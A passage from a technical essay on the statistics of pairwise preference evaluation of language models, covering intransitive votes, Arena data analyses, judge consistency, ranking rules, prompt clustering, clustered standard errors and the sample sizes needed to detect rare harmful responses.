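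$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

For example, suppose D beats A, B and C, which form a cycle. D has three wins and the others have one each. D beats both other items in three of the four triples, so the only circular triad is A, B and C.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) recommends converting this count into the *coefficient of consistency*, $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$. The maximum count, $T_{\max}$, is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for an odd number of items $n$ and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for an even number. Four items can have at most two circular triads, so $\zeta$ is 0.5 in the example. In a large set, coin flips would make a quarter of all triples circular, which is close to the maximum, so a value near zero means the verdicts are about as consistent as coin flips.

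Sparse sampling makes circular triads hard to observe, because a triad is visible only if raters have compared all three of its pairs. If an evaluator includes each pair with probability $p$, a share $p^3$ of the triples is complete. For example, about 2,600 random pairs of Arena's 427 models would complete about 300 of nearly 13 million triples. The share of circular triads among complete triples is still an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples as long as the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the votes, which it does in adaptive sampling.

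Counting triads also ignores the size of each majority. A cycle of 51% preferences counts the same as a cycle of 90% preferences, although chance explains the former much more easily. Adding up log-odds around a loop uses the margins as well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sum for A, B and C must be zero:

$$(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0.$$

In an earlier example with 100 votes on each pair, A beat B 60 times, B beat C 65 times, and A beat C 64 times. The sum of the log-odds around the loop is $0.41 + 0.62 - 0.58 = 0.45$, with a standard error of about 0.36, so chance could easily produce a discrepancy of this size. If each of the three raters in Condorcet's example is replaced by a third of a large population, every pair has log-odds of 0.69 and the sum is 2.08.

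The *Hodge decomposition* extends this calculation to a whole comparison graph. It treats log-odds like surveyors' measurements of the height differences between pairs of places. The differences around any closed loop should add up to zero. When they don't, the surveyors can find the heights that best fit all the measurements and see how much remains unexplained. In the decomposition, scores take the place of heights, and the unexplained remainder is the *cyclic component*. The score differences and the cyclic component are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. An evaluator can therefore calculate the cyclic component's share of the total.

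When each pair in a triangle has the same number of votes, the fit spreads the loop sum evenly over the three pairs. Here the sum is 0.45, so each pair's log-odds change by 0.15. A's log-odds over B fall from 0.41 to 0.26, B's over C fall from 0.62 to 0.47, and A's over C rise from 0.58 to 0.73, or a 67% win rate. The cyclic share is about 8%, but chance alone is enough to explain the cycle, so the share means little until the evaluator compares it with what noise alone would produce.

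### A test on Arena votes

Xing made that comparison with 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models and 15,001 votes on 74 of the 496 possible pairs. The cyclic share of the log-odds was 4.2%.

To measure how much of the cyclic share came from noise, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these votes and simulated 2,000 new sets from it, with the same number of votes on each pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. A share as high as the observed one would arise by chance less than 1% of the time ($p = 0.008$), so one score per model doesn't fully explain how people voted.

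The effect is small, however. An evenly split vote carries one bit of information, and the best Bradley–Terry fit loses 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed win rates, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise. For closely matched models, the corrected loss corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in a win rate, or about 15 rating points. If newer models show a similar misfit, Arena's ranking could disagree with the majority of head-to-head votes between models as close as the top two in November 2026, which were seven points apart, but would rarely do so for models 50 points apart.

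Xing didn't identify any particular cycle. The largest loop sum was about 3.0 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given the number of triangles. The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100, but counting each tie as half a win raised the $p$-value to 0.06.

The excess may also come from differences among the many prompts and people whose votes are combined, rather than from uneven attention. Near-copies could contribute too, because votes between them are more decisive, which also stops log-odds from adding up. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this decisiveness counts against attention as the main explanation, since raters should find near-copies hard to tell apart and vote on them less decisively.

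### Whether single raters cycle

Arena data can't show whether an individual's preferences form a cycle, because testing this requires one person to judge all three pairs of the same three answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

The closest evidence on AI answers is about how often people repeat their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

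If each verdict has the same independent chance $\theta$ of being a slip, two verdicts agree with probability $1 - 2\theta(1-\theta)$. Agreement of 68% gives $\theta = 20\%$, and slips alone would produce cycles in about 16% of triples. Slips probably produce fewer cycles than this, because people are less likely to confuse the best of three responses with the worst than to confuse two that are adjacent in rank, and because the 32% of changed verdicts includes any that moved to "about the same".

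People judging search results were far more consistent. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that when crowd workers had to choose one result from each pair, 96% of triples were transitive in their combined verdicts. An earlier study it cites found at least 98% for single judges. These figures may overstate consistency for AI outputs, since two good answers may be harder to separate than a relevant page and an irrelevant one.

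Allowing ties reduced the share of transitive triples to 75%. When workers rated A as equal to B and B as equal to C, they rated A as equal to C only 32% of the time. Two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. A tie in the votes is therefore weak evidence that two items would do equally well against a third.

### Model judges and the choice of baseline

Researchers know more about cycles in the verdicts of model judges, which can compare every pair cheaply, than in those of people. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers but tested only models for cycles. Of the triples they could test, 4.7% formed cycles under GPT-4o's verdicts, 12.2% under Llama 4's and 15.3% under Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

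*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect of intransitive judgements on the ranking in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares every model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. In four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was intransitive on 21% to 23%, close to the rate for coin flips. Much of the inconsistency came from the order in which the judge saw the answers. Showing each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity, but some remained on prompts where order didn't affect its choices.

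When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 models, but the win rates still didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. The model implies that GPT-4-Turbo's answers should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72%.

Small discrepancies of this kind were enough to make the ranking depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Comparing exact positions is a strict test, because two nearly equal models can swap places after a tiny change in their win rates. Still, an evaluator who uses only one baseline cannot detect that the ranking depends on it.

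The Arena votes and GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences are therefore more alike than the headline results suggest. Both differ slightly from what a single score per model would predict, and neither study found a clear cycle between whole models. AlpacaEval's rankings are less stable because it ranks every model by its results against one opponent, whereas Arena compares each model with many.

Repeated verdicts by one model can also form a cycle without any random errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains some of these cycles as a mixture of several internally consistent orders. This is Condorcet's example with one judge in place of three raters. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend counting circular triads and also checking whether repeated runs produce the same ranking. They had three models prioritize homeless people and emergency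 patients. Llama had the fewest circular triads, but Qwen produced the most stable rankings.

### What a sparse design leaves out

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If all three pairs get the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model gives the items equal scores. Now suppose an evaluator collects a third fewer votes by leaving out one pair.

| Pair left out | Fitted order | Win rate the fit predicts for the missing pair | True win rate |
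|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | A, B, C | A beats C 69% of the time | 40% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B beats A 69% of the time | 40% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C beats B 69% of the time | 40% |

Each design gives a different order, so the evaluator's choice of which pair to skip determines the ranking. Each order fits its two observed pairs perfectly but wrongly predicts the skipped one, because the item ranked first would lose to the item ranked last. More votes on the observed pairs would shrink the error bars without correcting that prediction.

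Whether a design can reveal cycles depends on its loops. A connected comparison graph has

$$\text{number of links} - \text{number of items} + 1$$

independent loops, and each gives one check on whether the log-odds add up. Xing's 74 pairs and 32 models gave 43 such checks. The designs for eight items from earlier differ sharply in how many they provide:

| How raters compare eight items | Pairs used | Independent loops | Triangles |
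|---|---|---|---|
| Chain or star | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Each item meets three others, like the corners of a cube | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Two groups of four, every item meeting all of the other group and none of its own | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Two groups of four, complete inside, each item also meeting one counterpart | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 21 | 56 |

A chain and a star are both trees, so some set of scores fits any result on their seven pairs, unless one item in a pair wins every vote. Comparing every new model with one baseline forms a star, so a single AlpacaEval ranking cannot reveal intransitive judgements. The two designs with 16 pairs have the same number of loops, but only one contains triangles. In the other, an evaluator would find no circular triads, however inconsistent the votes, and would have to add up the log-odds around loops of four instead.

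Closing a loop helps only if its pairs have enough votes. If each pair in a triangle is close to even and has $m$ votes, the loop sum has a variance of about $12/m$. By the reasoning behind the binomial rule, detecting a sum of $S$ then requires about $126/S^2$ votes per pair. The 60% cycle has a sum of 1.22, so it requires roughly 90 votes per pair. A triangle with the typical misfit in Xing's data has a sum of about 0.25 and requires nearly 2,000. Xing had about 200 votes per pair, which helps explain why the excess was visible across the whole graph but not in any particular triangle.

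Sorting hides cycles even more thoroughly because it skips the comparisons whose results seem to follow from earlier ones. Suppose the majorities are again A over B, B over C and C over A. If merge sort starts with A and B, it places A first, then compares C with A and returns C, A, B. Starting with B and C gives A, B, C, and starting with C and A gives B, C, A. Each run stops after two comparisons without detecting a conflict. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PairS, their version of merge sort, also assumes transitivity to some extent.

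### A wrong order from correct majorities

An evaluator who compares every pair and finds no cycle can still get the wrong order. Xing gives an example in which A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and most raters choose the better item in every pair. Raters pay much more attention to the difference between B and C than to the others, perhaps because C's faults are obvious only beside B. In one version, the log-odds are as follows:

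| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The loop sum is $0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0$. Fitting scores spreads that discrepancy over the three pairs, which pulls A's log-odds over B below zero. With equal votes on every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a 47% chance of beating B. B's large margin over C raises its score enough to rank it first, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B.

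More votes of the same kind don't help, because the fitted scores settle on the wrong order. Xing proves that votes alone can't establish which order is right. Without limits on attention and on habits such as favouring a format, any set of true values can produce any set of win rates. For example, the votes between A and B would be the same if B were better but raters liked A's formatting. An evaluator who trusts the majorities over the fitted scores is assuming that such habits are too weak to reverse the majorities.

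The example also requires extreme differences in attention. The pair B and C gets ten times as much as the pair A and C, while individuals in the experiment with tilted bars differed sixfold. The example's loop sum is about eight times the typical misfit in Xing's Arena data. Reversals on Arena are therefore plausible mainly between models with nearly equal scores.

### Choosing a ranking rule

The first remedy is to compare more pairs of models, which closes loops of comparisons and reduces the influence of any one opponent. Xu and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's fixed baseline with a *round robin*, in which every model meets every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the round-robin ranking had a rank correlation of 0.964 with Arena's human ranking, compared with 0.950 for the fixed-baseline ranking.

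They also tested a design with fewer comparisons, in which each new model faces only a few opponents near its estimated place. In a list of 427 models, a new model would need nine opponents instead of 426. The results agreed with the human ranking almost as well as those of the full round robin. But the design may miss a cycle between the new model and those opponents, as sorting does.

With votes on every pair, the evaluator still has to decide how to turn inconsistent majorities into a ranking. Average win rates give the same order as Bradley–Terry scores when every pair has equal votes, so using them doesn't correct Xing's example, where A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%.

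An item's *Copeland score* is the number of other items it beats by a majority, regardless of margin. In Xing's example, A scores two, B one and C none, which is the right order. Another rule finds the *minimum feedback arc set*, the smallest set of verdicts whose reversal removes all cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that researchers have recently used it to repair rankings made by language models. For the 60% cycle, reversing any one of the three verdicts works equally well, so this rule leaves three possible orders.

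An evaluator can also report a *top set*, the smallest group whose members all beat every item outside it. Repeating this on the remaining items gives a ranking in tiers. *BlitzRank* (2026) ranks documents this way and treats items in the same cycle as tied.

The rules can disagree even when one item beats all the others. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which D beats A 53% of the time, B 52% and C 51%. The other three form a cycle, with A beating B 51% of the time, B beating C 51% and C beating A 54%.

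| Rule | 60% cycle | Xing's example | Four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, or Bradley–Terry with equal votes | All tied | B, A, C | D, C, B, A |
| Copeland score | All tied | A, B, C | D, then the others tied |
| Tiers of top sets | All tied | A, B, C | D, then the others tied |

All three rules choose D, so a cycle lower in the ranking doesn't prevent an evaluator from finding the best response. Copeland scores and tiers can differ in larger cycles. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B have two wins each and C and D have one, so the Copeland score ranks A and B higher, while the top set contains all four.

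Rules that use only the direction of each majority can require many more votes than average win rates do. D is preferred to C only 51% of the time, and detecting a preference that small takes more than 26,000 votes. If chance reverses that result, D joins the cycle and the top set grows from one response to four, but D's average win rate falls by only about one point. Average win rates are therefore better for an evaluator with few votes, provided the results include a warning about any loops that don't add up. Copeland scores and top sets suit a short list with enough votes to settle every pair.

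A more flexible statistical model can represent cycles without choosing an order. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response several numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, response $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and its log-odds of beating $j$ are

$$a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

If $b$ equals 1 for every response, this becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the responses are instead three points spaced evenly around a circle, each one beats the next and the last beats the first. More pairs of numbers allow more complicated patterns, and with enough pairs the model can fit any set of win rates.

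On a test with cyclic preferences, this model predicted the verdicts almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues constructed the cycles from ratings of several attributes, so the test shows that the model can learn cycles but doesn't show that raters often produce them. The model predicts only which output wins each comparison, so an evaluator still has to choose a rule for turning those predictions into a ranking.

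Arena votes give little reason to use such models for ranking whole AI systems. Bakshi and colleagues tested a version with four numbers for each AI system and other flexible models, including one with a separate multiplier for each pair, as Xing's account suggests. These models predicted held-out votes at most 0.02% better than plain Bradley–Terry, and they did worse than it on held-out pairs. A correction with six extra parameters, based on which AI systems were related, improved predictions by about 0.09% on a random sample of held-out votes, mostly by predicting ties better.

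## What averaging over clusters hides or reverses

A model's overall win rate averages over every kind of prompt that people wrote, so it depends on how much weight each kind gets. Two reasonable ways of weighting the same votes can produce different winners.

### How the weights pick the winner

Suppose an evaluator has sorted the prompts into clusters. Let $p_k$ be the share of votes that model B wins against model A in cluster $k$, and let $w_k$ be that cluster's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. B's overall win rate is then

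$$\sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

Pooling all the votes doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because it gives each cluster a weight equal to its share of the votes.

Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary, and B wins 55% of the votes on them. The other 10% are hazardous, such as questions about drug doses, and B wins only 20% of the votes on those.

| Weighting | Weight of hazardous prompts | B's win rate | A's win rate |
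|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 10% | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| Hazardous prompts count double | 18% | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| Equal weight for each cluster | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The two models tie when hazardous prompts have one seventh of the total weight, so A wins if a hazardous prompt counts more than 1.5 times as much as an ordinary one.

Weighting by use shows which model people would prefer on a typical prompt. Weighting by importance suits an evaluator who cares about consequences, but those weights can't be derived from the votes, which record which answer is better and not how much harm the worse one would do. The result of equal weighting depends on how finely the evaluator divides the prompts, so it isn't neutral. If the ordinary prompts form nine clusters instead of one, equal weighting gives the hazardous cluster 10% of the weight, and B wins again.

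The overall difference is also much harder to detect than the difference in the hazardous cluster. By the binomial rule, about 29 votes are enough to detect the preference margin of 0.30 against B on hazardous prompts, but detecting B's overall lead of 0.015 takes about 11,700. A random sample of 290 votes would include about 29 on hazardous prompts, but its overall result would have a standard error of about three percentage points, twice B's lead. An evaluator who looked only at the total would see a tie, even though the same votes contain good evidence that B does badly on hazardous prompts.

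Averaging over clusters can reverse a result that holds in every cluster if an evaluator compares each of two models with a third on a different mix of prompts. Suppose A beats a baseline on 80% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones, while B beats it on 75% and 35%. If 80% of A's prompts are hard and 80% of B's are easy, A's overall win rate is 48% and B's is 67%, although A did better on both kinds. This reversal, known as *Simpson's paradox*, can't happen when both models answer the same prompts. It could affect a leaderboard whose models were active at different times, and applying the same cluster weights to every model prevents it.

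### Uncertainty with one representative per cluster

An evaluator needs fewer votes if raters judge only one representative prompt from each cluster, but then can't tell how much the other prompts differ from it. Suppose two models are evenly matched on average across a cluster, but one model's win rate has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across prompts. The evaluator can collect 500 votes on one prompt or spread them over several prompts drawn at random.

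| Prompts | Votes on each | Standard error if all votes were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 25 | 20 | 2.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 1 | 500 | 2.2 points | 22.4 points |

If all 500 votes are on a single prompt, they measure that prompt's win rate precisely but provide very little information about the cluster's win rate. Choosing the prompt nearest the centre of the cluster might reduce the error, but the votes can't show whether it did.

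Votes on the same prompt are correlated, because a prompt that suits one model tends to win it votes from every rater. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes on one prompt and each prompt gets $m$ votes, each vote shares its prompt with $m-1$ others. The variance of the average is therefore larger than it would be for independent votes by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

which survey statisticians call the *design effect*. In the table, $\rho$ is about 0.2. Ten votes per prompt would give a design effect of $1 + 9\times 0.2 = 2.8$, so 1,000 votes would carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. Detecting a 55% preference would then take about 2,940 votes instead of 1,050.

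The evaluator can estimate $\rho$ from how often raters agree. When two models are evenly matched overall, $\rho$ is twice the rate at which two raters agree on a prompt, minus one. Agreement of 60% means a correlation of 0.2. At that correlation, even unlimited votes on 100 prompts give only as much precision as $100/0.2 = 500$ independent votes, so the evaluator eventually needs new prompts to gain more precision.

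Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula for test questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. Let $n$ be the number of questions. For each group $c$, let $D_c$ be the sum of its questions' deviations from the overall average score, counting scores below the average as negative. The *clustered standard error* is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

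If the scores for questions in the same group tend to be all above or all below average, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. When the groups are equal in size, the formula reduces to the design effect. For human votes, a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, and each group contains the votes on one prompt or closely related prompts.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column applies the design effect to Miller's figures.

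| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error relative to ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

These tests have answer keys, so they show how large the correction can be but not how large it is for human votes. Miller also gives an invented example in which two models differ by 2.7 points on MGSM. The difference is just significant with ordinary standard errors but indistinguishable from noise with clustered ones. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that includes this correction.

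The clustered standard error formula needs votes on many groups. If every vote concerns one prompt, the deviations cancel and the standard error falls to zero, when the uncertainty is actually large. An evaluator using representative prompts should therefore draw several at random from each cluster. The same applies when prompts are chosen by clustering the differences between two models' answers, where each cluster contributes a single judgement.

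### How much rankings differ by type of prompt

The example with hazardous prompts would matter little if models kept nearly the same order on every kind of prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with Arena votes on ten models. Arena tags each prompt with any of ten categories that apply. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which model $i$ has the score

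$$\beta_{0i} + \sum_t x_t\,\beta_{it},$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the prompt has tag $t$ and 0 otherwise. Each model therefore has a basic score and an adjustment for each tag. They also calculated a 95% interval for each model's rank, which includes every place that the votes can't rule out. The table gives estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with the intervals in brackets.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Problem solving |
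|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 9 (6–10) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 8 (1–10) |

Combining tags sharpened the contrast. Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones, and neither interval included any other rank. Qwen-Max ranked second on the coding prompts and ninth on the creative ones, with intervals of 1–3 and 4–10. An overall ranking hides these differences, and Grok-4's results on creative prompts would badly mislead a developer choosing a coding assistant.

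The same results also show why an evaluator should be cautious about category rankings. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for problem solving, but its interval ran from first to eighth. In a separate analysis of five older models, the votes showed no clear difference between any of them on prompts longer than 1,127 tokens. Many real prompts have several tags, so the single-tag rankings also depend on the assumption that adjustments for different tags add up. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were in the top five for all ten categories, so an average describes them fairly well.

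Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analyzed about 89,000 Arena votes that picked a winner, involving 52 models and prompts in 116 languages. They fitted separate rankings to groups of votes defined by language and task, then looked for a small set of rankings that together "cover" most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability of winning. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the single overall ranking covered 21%.

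That comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it. A ranking with widely spaced scores and its reverse would together cover nearly every vote, even if the votes were coin flips. The paper also reports that 72% of the votes were cancelled by an opposing vote on the same pair, though its abstract gives the share as nearly two thirds. Raters who all had the same 64% preference on every pair would produce the same 72%.

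The spread of the scores is better evidence, because it was much wider for language groups than for random groups of votes. Language probably matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, too few to connect all 52 models, and Moondra and colleagues tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. The dataset also doesn't identify voters, so it can't separate differences between people from noise in one person's votes.

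### Learning the clusters from votes

Categories such as "mathematics" may combine prompts on which different models do best. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, instead form clusters from both the prompts' embeddings and the results of comparisons. Each cluster has a centre and its own Bradley–Terry scores. For prompt $q$ and cluster $k$, the method calculates a mismatch

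$$\ell_{qk} = (\text{error in predicting the comparisons on } q) - \lambda\,(\text{similarity of } q \text{ to the centre}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the influence of the embedding. A prompt can belong partly to several clusters, with shares proportional to $e^{-\ell_{qk}/T}$. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, a prompt whose mismatch is 0.1 lower for one of two clusters belongs 73% to that cluster and 27% to the other. The method then refits the centres and scores using these shares, recalculates the shares, and repeats until they settle.

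In one case, the method split a group of chemistry prompts that were close in embedding space. Prompts about interpreting measurements or calculations mostly went to one cluster, and prompts about designing something under constraints mostly went to another. The first cluster also included prompts about materials such as liquid crystals, and these prompts required similar reasoning about causes and effects.

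About three comparisons per prompt were enough to form useful clusters. The method assigns a new prompt to a cluster using its embedding and one further comparison. The table shows how much clustering reduced the error in predicting other comparisons on new prompts, relative to one overall ranking. The figures are averages over three benchmarks with 30 clusters.

| What the method uses to place a new prompt | Clusters from embeddings alone | Clusters from embeddings and comparisons |
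|---|---|---|
| Its embedding | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Its embedding and one comparison | 8.1% | 26.1% |

The headline advantage of 18 percentage points therefore depends on having a comparison for every new prompt. Without one, learning clusters from comparisons adds only about a point. The learned clusters also beat subject labels assigned by humans by 17.6 points on three datasets, but the method using human labels didn't get the extra comparison. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, ranking models separately by subject predicted results slightly worse than one overall ranking.

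Automatic judges supplied all the comparisons, and human votes would probably be noisier. Wu, Silwal and Zhang found that the method still worked well when they replaced up to 20% of the extra comparisons with coin flips, making up to about 10% of those comparisons wrong. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, a single vote goes against the majority 40% of the time. Three human votes per prompt might therefore give much worse clusters.

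An evaluator who forms clusters from votes should use new votes to measure the differences between the clusters. Putting the prompts that A won in one cluster and the prompts that B won in another guarantees a large difference in the original votes, even if every vote was random.

### Clusters of raters

People's tastes can vary as much as prompts do. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) groups raters by their votes. With 20 items there are 190 possible pairs, and most raters judge only a few, so their raw records are hard to compare. The method replaces each record with 20 numbers, one per item, equal to the item's wins minus its losses in that rater's votes. It then groups raters with similar numbers and fits a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each group, using one sample of the votes for grouping and another for the rankings. The paper proves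 that a few misplaced raters do little damage to a group's ranking.

The number of votes each rater must cast grows roughly with the square of the number of groups, apart from logarithmic factors. Arena's early visitors cast fewer than three votes each on average, which is probably too few to sort them into groups reliably.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single leaderboard can poorly serve a large minority of users. In its example, 60% of users rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Every pair splits 60 to 40, so the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the majority's order. Its top three models are the three that the minority likes least.

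The same vote totals can come from a population for which the ranking works well. Haghtalab and colleagues construct ten equal groups of users whose combined votes also split 60 to 40 on every pair, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C. An evaluator can't distinguish the two populations from pooled votes, however many there are. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to know which votes came from the same person, and each person has to judge several pairs.

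The proposed remedy is a ranking with *local stability*. A top-$k$ list is locally stable if, for each model outside it, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to every model on the list. In the example, 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C, which is more than a third, so the top three fail. Moving F up to third place fixes this. The top two, A and B, already pass, because 40% is less than half.

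The algorithm builds such a ranking by picking a few models, finding the users whom those models serve poorly, and picking more models for them. Each user makes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $k$, and the algorithm chooses the pairs as it goes. The proven guarantee is weak because it allows the share of dissatisfied users to be about 16 times the $1/k$ limit for a single list and about 64 times for a full ranking. It therefore sets no useful limit for the top 64 places of a full ranking.

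The algorithm did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 Arena models and simulated users whose tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 prompt categories. When users stayed close to those rankings, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed the test. The new rankings passed it for lists of every length. The simulation assumes that each user ranks the models in one fixed order based on a prompt category, so it doesn't show how many real people Arena's top models fail to serve.

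A stable ranking also means something different from an ordinary one. In the example, F takes third place although 60% of users like it least. Such a ranking suits someone who will try several models, but not a developer who must choose one for everyone.

### The case for averaging

A developer who can release only one model needs a single number to compare models, and weighting clusters by use is a natural way to get one. Averaging is less necessary if the developer can send different prompts to different models. In the example with hazardous prompts, using A for those and B for the rest would give people the answer they prefer 57.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for B alone, provided the system reliably recognises hazardous prompts.

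Averages are also more precise than win rates for individual clusters. With 1,000 votes on two evenly matched models, the overall win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the votes are divided equally among ten clusters, each cluster's win rate has a standard error of 5 points. Even if the models were equally good in every cluster, the highest cluster win rate would typically be about 58% and the lowest about 42%. An evaluator who tested each cluster at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that doesn't exist.

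The choice of weights also affects precision. If 900 of the 1,000 votes concern ordinary prompts and 100 concern hazardous ones, the standard error of B's win rate is 1.5 points when the clusters are weighted by use and 2.2 points when they are weighted equally, because equal weighting gives the smaller cluster more influence.

Correcting for the number of tests prevents most false alarms, and it requires few extra votes when a difference is large. With ten clusters, detecting the hazardous gap takes about 46 votes in that cluster instead of 29. Detecting a 55% preference in another cluster would take about 1,670 votes instead of 1,050, so small differences between clusters are often not worth pursuing.

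Another option is *partial pooling*, which moves each cluster's win rate towards the overall average, and further when the cluster has few votes. If true win rates vary between clusters with a standard deviation of 5 points, a cluster with 100 votes moves about halfway, so 58% becomes 54% when the average is 50%. This removes much of the noise, but it can hide a real exception. B's win rate in the hazardous cluster, which has only 29 votes, would rise from 20% to above 40%. An evaluator who already knows that a cluster matters should therefore report its result separately, with its own standard error.

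## Detecting safety-relevant differences with few human judgements

An evaluator can report a hazardous cluster separately only if the study detects a difference there. A small preference study can miss a dangerous difference because the failure is too rare to appear in the sample, and collecting more votes can help with that. It can also miss the difference because raters don't notice the harm or are asked only which answer they like better, and more votes don't solve either problem.

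### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance that $n$ responses include no harmful one is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the fraction equals 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 responses. For small $p$ the number needed is about $3/p$, so detecting a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses takes about 3,000 responses. A clean result doesn't rule out a slightly rarer failure, since a model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of giving 299 harmless responses in a row.

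Responses to the same prompt usually aren't independent. Suppose a model fails every time on 1% of prompts and never on the others. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts make 300 responses, but the chance that any of them is a failure is only 26%.

Finding a failure by reading responses takes far fewer judgements than detecting it from a win rate. If two models are evenly matched except that one gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and raters always reject it, the flawed model wins 49.5% of votes instead of 50%. By the binomial rule, detecting that difference takes about 105,000 votes. The 1,000 votes that a new model needs to join Arena's leaderboard would include about ten of the harmful responses, which would lower its win rate by half a percentage point, less than the standard error of 1.6 points. An evaluator could find the problem by reading the losing responses, but not from the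 score alone.

Comparing two failure rates requires checking more responses than finding one failure does. To tell a 2% rate from a 1% rate with 90% power, people have to check about 3,100 responses from each model.

### Harmful responses inside a cluster

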